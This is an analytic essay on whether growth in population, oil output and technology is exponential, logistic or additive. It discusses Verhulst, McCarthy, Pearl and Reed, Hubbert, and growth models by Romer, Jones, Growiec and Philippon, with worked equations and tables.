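Critics of growth usually assume that demand grows exponentially, while defenders assume that technology does. Others reject exponential growth as the default assumption for either. They consider it a temporary phase and think forecasters should expect growth to slow and eventually stop. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a forum post, takes this view to an extreme, calling exponentials "always the wrong model" of growth because no growth lasts forever. It explains apparently exponential growth in the historical record as a series of S-shaped curves stacked on top of one another.

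Growth in anything physical must end, but it doesn't have to end by levelling off. In the World3 model, population and industry rise and then collapse. Stacked S-curves are hard to test, because whenever growth passes an expected ceiling, a forecaster can add another curve. So anyone who replaces an exponential with an S-curve still has to give a reason for the slowdown and for the height of the ceiling.

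### Verhulst's braking term

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst first worked on the problem of exponential growth in the 1830s. Cramer (2003) reports in *The origins and development of the logit model* that Verhulst's teacher, the statistician Quetelet, knew that exponential growth eventually leads to impossible numbers and asked him to look into it.

*Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) translates long extracts from Verhulst's 1845 memoir, in which he accepted Malthus's law for people with plenty of land. He reasoned that if 1,000 people become 2,000 in 25 years, there is no reason why the 2,000 should not become 4,000 in the next 25. In American censuses from 1790 to 1840, the population did grow about 2.1-fold every 25 years. But he thought such growth needed exceptional conditions, such as a vast, fertile territory and settlers from an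 advanced civilization. He observed that in Europe the surplus of births over deaths was steadily shrinking as a share of the population.

He therefore added a brake, which starts to work when good land becomes hard to find. If the population at that moment is b, then afterwards

(1/p)(dp/dt) = l − n(p − b)

Here p is the population, l is the growth rate before the brake starts, and n is the brake's strength. This is the logistic curve, with a ceiling of b + l/n.

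Verhulst had a reason for the slowdown but not for its exact form. He wrote that one could make "an infinite number of hypotheses" about how the growth rate declines, and that he had taken the simplest. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a population grows by 3% a year when it numbers one million and by 2.5% when it numbers two million. Those two observations are consistent with all of these brakes:

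| How the growth rate falls | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| By the same amount for each million people added (logistic) | 7 million |
| By the same amount each time the population doubles (Gompertz curve) | 64 million |
| By the same fraction each time the population doubles | none |

Verhulst's own estimates of the population ceiling were unstable too. According to Cramer, he made the curve pass through Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845 and found a limit of 6.6 million. Two years later he changed the term that slows growth and got 9.5 million. A later author repeated the calculation with newer figures and got 13.7 million. For France, Verhulst found a limit of 40 million. By 2003 Belgium had 10.2 million people and France 58.7 million.

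### McCarthy's argument about demand

Verhulst's brake was a shortage of land. John McCarthy proposed a different one, which was that people would have enough.

In his October 1973 comments on *The Limits to Growth*, McCarthy had "little quarrel with the simulations". He thought that World3's conclusions followed from its assumptions, and that one could probably prove this mathematically without a computer. His main objection was to the assumption that production is proportional to the stock of capital and that society always reinvests a fixed share of output. This assumption suits an economy in which people want more than factories can make, as McCarthy believed was still true in every country. But it fails once people's wants are satisfied, or once supplies rather than factories limit production. He argued that demand for an industry's products limits investment in that industry, and that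 the same must be true of the industrial economy as a whole.

In the earlier example of the 1972 book's industrial loop, investing 24% of output made capital grow by 3% a year. If the share invested fell to 15% because customers had enough goods, investment would only replace worn-out machines, and growth would stop without any shortage.

McCarthy compared the modellers to someone who tells a hungry man to stop eating his soup because another ten hours of non-stop eating would kill him, when the man will stop once he is full. McCarthy's note *On Limits to Growth* describes a similar diner, who would burst if he never stopped eating. He concluded that people should ask whether the next increase in production is worthwhile, not what would happen if production grew indefinitely.

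In his other example, he suggested that someone who fitted an exponential to American beef production between 1870 and 1890 might predict that every American would have to eat a cow a day by 1930. The figure is a comic exaggeration. If an American in 1890 ate a fifth of a cow a year, consumption per head would have to grow by about 21% a year to reach it. But the example does show that a fitted curve leaves out the limit on how much beef people eat. He also cited Mark Twain's joke that the Mississippi, which had become 100 miles shorter in 100 years as it cut through its own bends, would one day disappear. Twain's extrapolation is linear, so the error isn't limited to exponentials.

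McCarthy thought that existing uses of energy in America, like beef consumption, would reach saturation at a level that could be calculated. He believed the world already had the technology to supply that much to everyone, and he guessed that use would level off at less than three times the American level per head. That still allows a long period of growth, because use per head takes 55 years to triple at 2% a year.

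He also complained that World3 "makes no attempt to model demand", which isn't quite fair. In the model, mineral use per head levels off as people grow richer. But that limits people's use of materials, not their demand for industrial goods, so his objection to the investment rule still stands.

Critics of growth would probably reply that new wants keep appearing. Jevons had already argued that there was no limit to new uses for coal. McCarthy partly conceded the point for energy. He could not think of any major new use but did not want to rule one out, and if one appeared, people would have to work out whether they could afford it. This concession considerably weakens his case for a ceiling on energy use. Adding up the present uses of energy gives the saturation level for those uses only, and the number of uses can keep growing, unlike the amount a person can eat.

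The comparison with a meal is also weak because a diner feels full within minutes and suffers the consequences of overeating himself, while pollution may harm other people decades later. McCarthy expected investment to stop as soon as it no longer produced "a net benefit to the population", but investors look at their own profits, which can stay high while the total benefit is negative. In his 1973 comments, he partly answered this objection by writing that shortages and pollution affect particular countries at particular times, and that those countries will then have to deal with them. That is reasonable for a polluted river, but less so for damage that crosses borders or appears long after its cause.

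McCarthy therefore gave a good reason to doubt that industrial growth will stay exponential until resources run out. He didn't show where growth would level off, and offered only a guess for energy.

### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed rediscovered the logistic curve without knowing of Verhulst's work. They began their paper, which Shulman quotes at length, by warning that fitting a curve to census data cannot by itself "demonstrate the fundamental law which causes the occurring change."

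Pearl and Reed started from the hypothesis that a population in a limited area grows in proportion both to its present size and to the area's unused capacity to support people. They also listed six conditions that any suitable curve should meet, including that it start near zero, approach a ceiling, and change only once from speeding up to slowing down. The logistic meets all six, but so do other curves, such as the Gompertz curve. Only the assumption of strict proportionality leads specifically to the logistic, and Pearl and Reed had no separate evidence for that assumption.

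Pearl and Reed made a logistic curve pass through the American census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, which gave a population ceiling of 197.27 million. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve's forecasts with later censuses.

| Year | Forecast (millions) | Census count (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 105.7 | +1.6% |
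| 1930 | 122.4 | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 131.4 | +3.7% |

This was a good forecast. An exponential that continued the growth rate of 1900–1910 would have given 163 million people in 1940, 24% too high, and a straight line that continued that decade's increase would have been 6% too high.

The predicted ceiling was much less accurate. When Pearl and colleagues refitted the curve with the three new censuses, the ceiling fell to 184 million. They found that the original and refitted curves both fitted the whole record "very well", and declined to say which would better predict the 1950 census. The United States passed both ceilings in the 1960s, and Cramer puts its population at about 270 million. Thirty more years of data had made the estimate less accurate because growth in the 1930s had been unusually slow.

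Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would keep to its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" of the conditions for growth, including economic and social ones. If conditions did change, they would fit a new curve. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) credits them with the idea that a population may pass through a series of logistic curves, moving to a higher ceiling before it gets near the old one. It attributes the later growth of the United States to the country being an open system, which people can enter from outside. All this may be true, but it makes the theory much less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster in 1940 could not have known from the curve that a new one was about to begin.

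### Why early data reveal so little about the ceiling

Early logistic growth is almost exponential, as the statistician Udny Yule pointed out in a 1925 address that Shulman also reproduces. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its maximum. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from that small decline in the growth rate, which errors in the data can easily hide or exaggerate.

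The method of fitting through three points shows how serious this is. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the reciprocal of the level is

1/x = 1/K + ce^(−at)

where a and c are constants. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the reciprocals of three counts taken at equal intervals, then

K = (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)/(u₁u₃ − u₂²)

In exponential growth, u₁u₃ equals u₂², so the denominator is zero and there is no ceiling. Early in logistic growth, the denominator is very close to zero, and a small change in one count can double the estimate of K or make it infinite.

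The next table shows the results of applying the formula to the American census. The second row uses the same three counts that Pearl and Reed used, and the last two columns show the effect of changing the middle count by 1%.

| Censuses used | Ceiling (millions) | Middle count 1% higher | Middle count 1% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790, 1820, 1850 | 431 | 219 | none |
| 1790, 1850, 1910 | 197 | 191 | 205 |
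| 1820, 1880, 1940 | 182 | 180 | 185 |

An error of 1% in the 1820 census would have left a statistician in 1850 unable to choose between a ceiling of 219 million and no ceiling. That is a modest error for a census. Pearl and colleagues thought the 1940 count might be wrong by roughly 3.7%, the amount by which their forecast missed it.

The estimates hardly change with later data, but they are still far too low. Once a population is past the halfway point, the data can show quite precisely where its present curve is heading, but not whether it will stay on that curve.

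The estimates also depend on the choice of a logistic curve. William Feller (1940), in *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology*, showed that other S-shaped functions fitted growth data as well as the logistic did, so a good fit was no evidence for a logistic law. One such function is the running total of the normal distribution, or bell curve. Cramer notes that it is almost identical to the logistic between 30% and 70% of the ceiling, and calls this "a sheer algebraic coincidence". Savageau points out that the running total of any probability distribution shows limited growth, so there are a huge number of candidates. Wolfram's *Comparison of Six Sigmoid Growth Curve Models* lets users generate data from one S-curve and fit the others to it, and reports that most fit about equally well.

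If the brake on growth depends on the population raised to the power 0.8, instead of on the population itself, a curve through the American censuses of 1790, 1850 and 1910 still comes within 4% of every census count in that period, as Pearl and Reed's logistic does. But its ceiling is 245 million people instead of 197 million. Neither Pearl and Reed's hypothesis about unused capacity nor the data available in 1920 could rule out this small change in the brake.

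### Hubbert's curve for oil

One way around this problem is to get the ceiling from somewhere other than the growth curve. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, wanted to know when American oil production would peak. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he took the ceiling from geology.

Production had grown exponentially at first, by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, and then more slowly. Even so, half of the oil that the country had produced by the end of 1955 came from the last 16 years. Hubbert's forecast used two facts that hold for any finite resource. Yearly production, P, starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. And the area under the production curve is the total amount ever produced, Q:

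Q = ∫₀^∞ P dt

If production rises to a single peak and then falls, cumulative production follows an S-curve whose ceiling is Q.

Hubbert estimated that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total, 130 billion on land and 20 billion offshore. It had already produced about 52.5 billion. He drew the rest of the production curve by hand on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. The remaining oil would fill only about four more rectangles under the curve. Production was still rising, and old fields decline slowly, so a large part of that oil had to come after the peak. This meant the peak was close, and he put it at about 1965. If the total were 50 billion barrels higher, the peak would come in about 1970.

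Replacing the hand-drawn curve with a logistic curve gives similar dates. The table starts from cumulative production of 52.5 billion barrels and the 1955 output of 2.42 billion. The US Department of the Interior considered the largest total reasonable in 1956.

| Total ever produced (billion barrels) | Peak year | Output at the peak (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1965 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1972 | 3.1 |
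| 300 | 1984 | 4.2 |

Doubling the total, Q, delays the peak by only 19 years, so Hubbert could get Q substantially wrong and still get the date roughly right.

According to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, the actual peak came in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels. That matches Hubbert's second date, although he had offered the larger total behind it only to test how much an underestimate would matter. Hubbert became famous, and output fell for 38 years after the peak, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008.

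After 2008, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing (cracking rock with high-pressure fluid) let companies produce oil from shale and other dense rocks. Output passed its 1970 level in 2018. Goff's *Limits to Growth* gives 12.9 million barrels a day for 2023, compared with 9.6 million in 1970. By 2021 the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, well above Hubbert's larger total.

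Hubbert's two facts remain true, but they don't limit production to one peak. He knew this and wrote that production could pass through "one or several maxima". One of his examples was Illinois, where production first peaked a few years after 1905, when geologists looked for oil by studying surface rocks. In 1937 oil companies began exploring there with seismographs, and in 1940 production reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert expected a third. Yet he drew the national curve with a single peak, like Ohio's, where production had declined since the 1890s. Ohio's output has since risen above its old peak as well.

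In 1956, when output was still rising, Hubbert correctly warned that it would peak within about 15 years and then go into a long decline. His method could not show whether that decline would be permanent, but Deming is too harsh in concluding that a forecast made from a single curve had "little to no predictive validity" from the start.

The main problem was Hubbert's estimate of the total, which covered oil that companies could extract with the techniques of 1956. Those techniques recovered only about a third of the oil in the ground. He expected better techniques to make the decline gentler, not to reverse it. Richard Gonzalez, a critic whom Deming quotes, wrote in 1957 that better techniques and new discoveries would prove estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels too low.

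Hubbert's defenders have two replies. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* stresses that his forecast was conditional on the technology and the estimated total of the time. Others, as Goff reports, apply the model only to conventional oil, which excludes oil from shale and deep water. Both replies narrow what the forecast covers. A conditional forecast can be correct and still fail to predict how much oil the country will produce. To predict that, Hubbert would have had to foresee which techniques companies would invent and what prices would make them worth using. His estimated total contained a forecast of technology, although it looked like a geological measurement.

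It also contained a forecast of demand. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe's example of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal. Its production rose and fell in a nearly symmetrical Hubbert curve, although plenty of anthracite remains in the ground. Production declined because people stopped wanting the coal, much as McCarthy expected growth to end.

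## What must be true for technology to grow exponentially

Hubbert's estimate of America's oil relied on an unstated forecast of technology. Defenders of growth make such forecasts openly when they assume that technology will keep improving by a constant percentage a year. Economists have studied what would sustain that constant rate, and most of their answers depend on how strongly existing knowledge helps people produce more knowledge.

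### Solow's assumed rate

Robert Solow, who later criticized the models of doom, published the standard model of economic growth in 1956. In his model, people invest a fixed share of their output in capital, but each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before. If output rises with the cube root of capital, for example, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26%. Investment also rises by 26%, but the amount of capital that wears out each year doubles, so as capital accumulates, investment eventually only replaces what wears out.

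Lasting growth in income per person must therefore come from technology. Solow's model has technology grow at a constant percentage rate that nothing else in the economy affects. This makes growth exponential by assumption.

The industrial feedback loop in *The Limits to Growth* and Jason Crawford's reinvestment formula both avoid diminishing returns by keeping the return on investment constant. Economists call such a model an AK model, after the equation Y = AK, in which output (Y) equals capital (K) multiplied by a constant (A). Capital can grow exponentially in this model without better technology, but only because doubling capital doubles output.

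### The knowledge equation

Later economists tried to explain technical progress as the work of researchers. Their basic equation is

dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive they are. The exponent φ says how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

g = δ·L·A^(φ−1)

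If φ is 1, doubling the stock of knowledge doubles each researcher's yearly output of new knowledge. If φ is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge helps, but less than proportionally. If φ is 0, it makes no difference, and if φ is negative, it makes research harder, perhaps because people find the easiest ideas first.

When the number of researchers is constant, this is the family of curves dx/dt = k·x^p with φ in place of p. In the table, knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year.

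| φ | Knowledge after 100 years | After 500 years | Growth rate after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 8.2 | about 1,050,000 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 7.4 | about 22,000 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 6.7 | about 3,300 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 36 | 0.33% |
| 0 | 3.0 | 11 | 0.18% |
| −2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.06% |

Only φ = 1 gives exponential growth. If φ is 1.05, knowledge becomes infinite after 1,000 years. Solow used a similar example to show how much the exact value matters. *A review of innovation-based growth models* (Groth, 2010) gives a version in which φ is also 1.05, but output becomes infinite after only 200 years because growth starts at 10% a year, much faster than in any rich economy today. With a more realistic starting rate, output would still become infinite, but later.

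### Romer's choice of φ = 1

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which firms pay for research because they expect to profit from it. Researchers invent designs for new capital goods, and a patent lets the owner of a design charge more for the good than it costs to make. The patent doesn't stop other inventors from learning from the design.

This works because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the program once.

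Romer set φ at 1, so in his model a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. He acknowledged that this made unbounded growth more of an assumption than a result. He chose this value partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were running out. He thought evidence, rather than a theory like his, would have to settle whether they ever would. He was mainly interested in what makes growth faster or slower, and he thought assumptions about the very distant future mattered little for that.

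Romer's argument for a positive φ is reasonable. An engineer today can achieve more than one with the same amount of schooling a century ago, because today's engineer can use what others have discovered since. But this doesn't show that φ is exactly 1, which would require an engineer's output of new knowledge to grow in proportion to the total stock of knowledge.

Economists have a good argument for proportionality in ordinary production. Building a second factory with identical machines and workers should double the output. Groth points out that this argument doesn't carry over to φ, because a second copy of existing knowledge adds no new knowledge.

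### Jones's objection

If φ is 1, the growth rate is δL, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. In two 1995 papers, the economist Charles Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen greatly while growth in rich countries had stayed roughly steady.

Crawford's example of computer chips shows the size of the problem. If φ were 1, the 18-fold rise in research effort would have made the number of transistors on a chip grow at 18 times the original rate, but according to Jones, it grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year.

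Romer's model also implies that governments can permanently speed up growth by subsidizing research. Jones also found evidence against this. *Endogenous Growth* (Dalgaard and Kreiner, 2003) summarizes his evidence that several rich countries had changed their taxes a great deal over the decades without much effect on their growth rates.

Jones therefore let φ be less than 1 and assumed that the number of researchers grows by a constant n percent a year. For the growth rate of knowledge, δ·L·A^(φ−1), to stay constant, the rise in L must exactly offset the fall in A^(φ−1). The first rises by n a year and the second falls by (1 − φ)g, so

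g = n/(1 − φ)

If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and φ is 0.5, knowledge grows by 2% a year in the long run. If growth in the number of researchers slows to 0.5%, growth in knowledge eventually slows to 1%. If φ is −2, roughly the value Jones infers for the whole American economy, 1% more researchers a year increases knowledge by only 0.33% a year.

This is a derived exponential, and it requires only that φ be below 1, not that it have an exact value. The economy also moves towards the long-run rate from other starting points. Suppose knowledge is growing by 4% a year when the long-run rate is 2%. Knowledge then accumulates so fast that research gets harder more quickly than the increase in researchers can offset, and growth slows. But with φ at 0.5, growth takes about 40 years to fall to 3% and about another 50 to reach 2.5%.

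A long period of steady growth can therefore come from causes that cannot last. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. The rest comes from more education, better use of people's talents, and a rising share of people doing research around the world. None of these can rise forever. For example, lifespan limits years of schooling, and the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. By this account, the country's roughly constant growth of about 2% a year has been well above its long-run rate.

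The number of researchers in the formula must also be the total for all the countries that produce and share ideas, not the number in a single country. Luxembourg and Singapore use ideas from all over the world, so their growth doesn't depend mainly on how many researchers they have themselves.

Other economists tried to keep φ = 1 without having growth speed up as the population rises. Alwyn Young, Peter Howitt and others built models in which a larger population develops more kinds of product. Twice as many researchers then work on twice as many products, so the number working on each one stays the same and its quality improves at a constant rate. Groth replies that knowledge about quality must still have an exponent of exactly 1, and the number of products must grow exactly as fast as the population. He cites a result by Chol-Won Li that if a product has k qualities that research can improve,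 policy can have a lasting effect on growth only if at least k + 1 such exact conditions hold.

### Why exactly 1?

Jones's formula doesn't require an exact value of φ, but it does require the number of researchers to grow exponentially. Other growth models rely on exact proportionality in the growth of capital, education or knowledge. Jones developed this point into what economists call the linearity critique, the objection that growth models need a reason for setting the exponent in dX/dt = αX^φ to exactly 1, whatever X stands for.

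Better education would have difficulty sustaining exponential growth if the number of researchers stayed constant. If every year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make that researcher about 2.7 times as productive, but the next generation gets only the same benefit from the same 20 years. For education to produce lasting exponential growth, children whose parents know twice as much would have to learn twice as much per hour at school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence that they do.

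The economist Jakub Growiec showed in 2007 that every model of steady exponential growth needs a knife-edge condition, which he defines as one that an arbitrarily small change in a parameter can break. The condition φ = 1 is a knife edge, but φ < 1 isn't, because small changes to a value such as φ = 0.5 leave it below 1. *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* (Growiec, 2010) extends the result to any smooth growth pattern that an economist chooses in advance.

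The proof starts with a model that produces the chosen pattern and adds a tiny constant to one of its equations. The original path does not satisfy the new equations, but the new path may differ too little to matter to a forecaster. For example, if dx/dt = 0.02x becomes dx/dt = 0.02x + 0.001, growth from a starting level of 1 is no longer exactly exponential, but its rate only falls from 2.1% a year towards 2%.

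Growiec's theorem about models of unbounded growth is more troubling. It shows that a different tiny change can make growth either stop or explode. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and follows one of these equations:

| Equation | Level after 100 years | After 345 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = 0.02x − 0.00002x² | 7.34 | about 500 | levels off at 1,000 |
| dx/dt = 0.02x | 7.39 | about 1,000 | keeps growing by 2% a year |
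| dx/dt = 0.02x + 0.00002x² | 7.44 | close to infinity | reaches infinity within months |

The first equation is a logistic curve. After a century the three levels are within 1.5% of each other, so no one could tell from economic data which equation was right. Growiec notes that no statistical test could rule out a small enough departure from φ = 1.

The theorem also applies to logistic curves and the slower curves, because each is a pattern chosen in advance. Growiec therefore concludes that economists cannot avoid knife-edge conditions by replacing the exponential with a more general curve, although a more general curve may need a more believable condition.

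He suggests three ways to interpret his results, without choosing between them. Economists might restrict their models to limited periods, over which small errors usually stay small. They might accept that all such models have knife edges and compare them by other standards. Or they might conclude that models designed to reproduce large-scale patterns are flawed, and build new ones from data about individuals and firms.

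How much the exact value of φ matters depends on the length of the forecast. Expecting technology to improve by about 2% a year for another 50 years doesn't require φ to be exactly 1, but anyone who claims that exponential technology will always outpace exponential demand has to justify that exact value.

Even over a few decades, a learning exponent of 1 can be a poor approximation. Groth compares two versions of a model in which firms learn by investing, one with an exponent of 0.8 and the other with an exponent of 1. Both start with the same increase in a subsidy for capital. After 60 or 70 years, the version with an exponent of 1 can predict twice as much capital relative to labour as the other.

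### Two attempts to avoid the knife edge

Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the problem comes partly from the equation economists chose. They quote Solow's remark that one would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect exactly constant returns, but the term A^φ is only a convenient way to describe research. With other equations, the growth rate of knowledge can fall for a long time and then settle at a positive level, even if the number of researchers never rises.

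One of their examples depends on how easily knowledge and researchers can replace each other. A simple case is

dA/dt = (√(bA) + √(cL))²

If b is 0.01, cL stays at 0.01, and A starts at 1, knowledge initially grows by 4% a year. The growth rate falls to 2.25% when the stock of knowledge has quadrupled and to 1.21% when it has risen 100-fold, but it never falls below 1%. Growth therefore becomes practically exponential without more researchers and without an exponent of 1 for knowledge in the usual sense.

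Dalgaard and Kreiner ask why a new piece of information should become useless for research just because people already have many others. This is a good question, but their example relies on a strong assumption. Even with no researchers (L = 0), knowledge in their equation still grows by 1% a year. If researchers and knowledge are harder to substitute for each other, growth in their formula eventually slows to zero when the number of researchers is constant. They concede that nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and think it would be very hard to find out from data.

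Groth proposes that the necessary proportionality could come from the accounting of a non-renewable resource. If S is the remaining stock and R is yearly use, then dS/dt = −R. If people use a constant fraction u of the stock each year, this becomes

dS/dt = −uS

The exponent on S is exactly 1, and both the stock and its use shrink exponentially.

An exponential decline in a resource can turn explosive growth into steady growth. Suppose researchers need the resource, so that new knowledge is proportional to A^1.2 and to R^0.2. With a constant supply of the resource, knowledge would reach infinity in a finite time. But if R falls by 1% a year, knowledge can grow steadily at 1% a year, because the shrinking supply slows growth exactly as much as the exponent above 1 speeds it up. An exponent of 1.3 on A would also allow steady growth, at about 0.67% a year.

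So the exponent on knowledge no longer needs an exact value. Groth adds that taking resources into account makes the limits to growth tighter. However, the accounting guarantees only that the stock falls by the amount people use, not that they use a constant fraction of it. In this example, steady growth is also unstable if the fraction is fixed. Growth speeds up if it starts slightly above 1% and dies away if it starts slightly below.

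### Slower growth that never stops

If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, knowledge still grows without limit. In the earlier table, it rises 36-fold in 500 years when φ is 0.5. Groth and colleagues quote Young as writing that the economy "grinds to a halt" in such a case, although only the growth rate approaches zero.

Output can grow faster than knowledge because people also accumulate capital. In the model, output depends on knowledge, capital and labour. If the exponent is one-third on capital and two-thirds on knowledge, output can grow in proportion to time to the power 1.5 even when knowledge grows by only a fixed amount each year. Output then rises by more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

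Growth also depends on whether people choose to keep doing research. Groth and colleagues imagine a planner who divides workers between research and manufacturing. If the planner gives future generations the same weight as present ones, research continues and growth never stops. But the economy ends in complete stagnation if the planner discounts the future at any constant positive rate, because the reward for research shrinks as knowledge accumulates until it no longer justifies giving up consumption today.

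Jones asked whether unending growth could survive such discounting, and suggested a model in which people learn by doing. Growth can continue forever in that model because workers add to knowledge through their ordinary work, so nobody has to give up output to produce it.

Groth and colleagues say the formula for slowing growth also fits the income records of rich countries since the Second World War remarkably well. In the fitted formula, Germany's growth falls from 12.4% a year in 1951 to about 1.3% half a century later, while Britain's falls only from 2.3% to about 1.9%. They don't claim that the formula fits the data better than a recovery from the war followed by exponential growth would.

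Slower growth of this kind would be enough for many of the defenders' purposes, as the additive case in Nordhaus's model showed, but it could not keep up with exponentially growing demand forever.

### Searching for ideas and combining them

The knowledge equation has researchers as an input and knowledge as an output, but it doesn't describe how researchers find new ideas. Some economists have tried to derive exponential growth from the process of searching for ideas.

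In 1997 Samuel Kortum modelled research as a series of random draws. Each draw is a possible technique, and firms use the best one found so far. How fast the best technique improves depends on how rare very good techniques are. Suppose the share of techniques better than some level z is z^(−2), so that one in 100 is better than 10 and one in 10,000 is better than 100. After N draws, the best technique is typically around √N. If the total number of draws grows by 2% a year, the best technique improves by about 1% a year.

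But this result depends on the distribution of techniques. If the share of techniques better than z is instead e^(−z), very good ones are much rarer, and the best of N draws is around ln N. The same 2% growth in the number of draws then improves the best technique by a fixed 0.02 a year, which is additive growth.

Researchers might also make new ideas by combining old ones, a possibility Martin Weitzman explored in 1998. In Dalgaard and Kreiner's account, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that people eventually cannot examine them all. Their limited capacity to process ideas then holds back growth, which may settle at a constant rate.

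In a 2023 paper, Jones treated each combination of ingredients as a random draw from the distribution in which very good techniques are extremely rare. N ingredients give 2^N possible combinations, which is about 1,000 for ten ingredients, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. The best of these draws is around ln(2^N), or about 0.69N. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does technology, even with such an unfavourable distribution.

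This explains how exponential growth could arise without the convenient distribution that Kortum needed. But if the number of ingredients grows additively, so does the best technique. Technology therefore grows exponentially only if the number of ingredients does, and that needs a separate explanation, such as exponential growth in the number of researchers.

### Population as the source of the exponential

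Jones thinks population is the one place where proportional growth has a clear reason, and compares it with cell division, in which each cell becomes two. Some bacteria can double every 20 minutes, and at that rate a colony would weigh as much as the Earth within two days. People also reproduce in proportion to their numbers, but nothing comparable makes each new idea lead to a fixed number of others.

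Solow doubted this argument. Growiec quotes his objection that birth rates probably depend on population size, and that fertility in rich societies is "surely a social phenomenon". Animal populations often follow logistic curves, and Growiec asks whether people are really so different.

Jones has a good reason for writing population growth as dL/dt = nL, but exponential growth also requires n to stay constant, and it has not. If n can change freely, the equation fits any population.

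Falling birth rates are therefore a serious problem for the defenders' case. If the world's population peaks in the 2080s, as the United Nations projects, and the share of people doing research stays the same, the number of researchers will stop growing too. In Jones's model, the growth rate of knowledge then falls towards zero, although knowledge can keep growing without limit.

If the population keeps shrinking after that, even unlimited growth becomes impossible. Suppose knowledge is growing at a rate g₀ when the number of researchers starts to fall by m a year. For φ below 1, solving the knowledge equation gives a ceiling of

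A₀[1 + (1 − φ)g₀/m]^(1/(1−φ))

where A₀ is the stock of knowledge at the start of the decline. If φ is 0.5, g₀ is 1% and m is 0.5%, knowledge can never rise above four times its starting level. Romer's assumption doesn't prevent this. With φ = 1, the ceiling is e^(g₀/m), or about 7.4 times the starting level.

The number of researchers can still grow for a while as the population shrinks. Jones points to the many talented people in China and India who never had the chance to do research, and to the barriers that kept women from becoming inventors. In the lecture note on growth theory, Groth suggests that larger cities and digital communication could also help for a long time. Doubling the share of people who do research would offset about 139 years of population decline at 0.5% a year, but that share cannot keep doubling. Jones also considers the possibility that artificial intelligence will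 replace people in producing ideas, which could speed up growth.

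## Whether measured productivity and income have grown exponentially

Theory alone can't show that technology grows exponentially, because nothing requires φ, the exponent on existing knowledge, to equal 1. Some economists have therefore used productivity and income records to test whether yearly gains rise in proportion to the level. They usually compare this with additive growth, in which the gains stay the same size.

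### Productivity by subtraction

Most of these tests use total factor productivity (TFP). Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists calculate it by dividing output by a weighted combination of the inputs they can measure:

A = Y/(K^α·L^(1−α))

A is total factor productivity (TFP), Y is output, K is the capital stock, L is hours worked, and α is the weight on capital. Suppose α is 0.3, output and capital both grow by 3% a year, and hours grow by 1%. Capital then accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the growth in output and hours for 0.7, so TFP grows by the remaining 1.4% a year.

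Measured productivity (A) includes everything not counted in capital (K) or labour (L), such as inventions, better management and errors in the statistics. It also includes education, unless the statistician counts a better-educated worker as more labour.

The definition of technology also affects the shape of the curve. Growth theorists often write technology as B = A^(1/(1−α)), a multiplier on labour alone, where A is TFP. If A grows exponentially, B does too, at a faster rate. But if A rises by a constant amount each year, B follows dB/dt = k·B^α, where k is a constant. With α at 0.3, B then grows more slowly than exponentially but faster than additively. So a finding that TFP grows additively does not apply to B, whereas a finding of exponential growth would.

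### Philippon's straight line

In *Additive Growth* (2022), the New York University economist Thomas Philippon argues that total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by constant amounts. If American TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of 2.45% in 1947. By the late 1980s TFP had doubled, so the same increase was only half as large in percentage terms, and by 2019 it was about 0.9%. Economists have long puzzled over this slowdown in productivity growth. Philippon's explanation is that they expected exponential growth, while TFP was growing linearly.

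Philippon's simplest test fits a straight line and an exponential to the years 1947–1983 and extends both to 2019. They fit about equally well up to 1983, but after that the line stays close to the data and the exponential climbs well above them. If TFP followed Philippon's line exactly, it would rise from 1 in 1947 to 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential through the 1947 and 1983 levels would reach 3.54 in 2019, which is 28% too high.

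Philippon then made forecasts from every year of a longer record, starting in 1890, and updated the estimated trend as new data came in. His table gives the typical error as a share of average TFP.

| Forecast for American TFP, 1890–2019 | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years ahead | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| 20 years ahead | 14.5% | 20.9% |

The additive forecasts also did better in each of the 23 countries in his main dataset.

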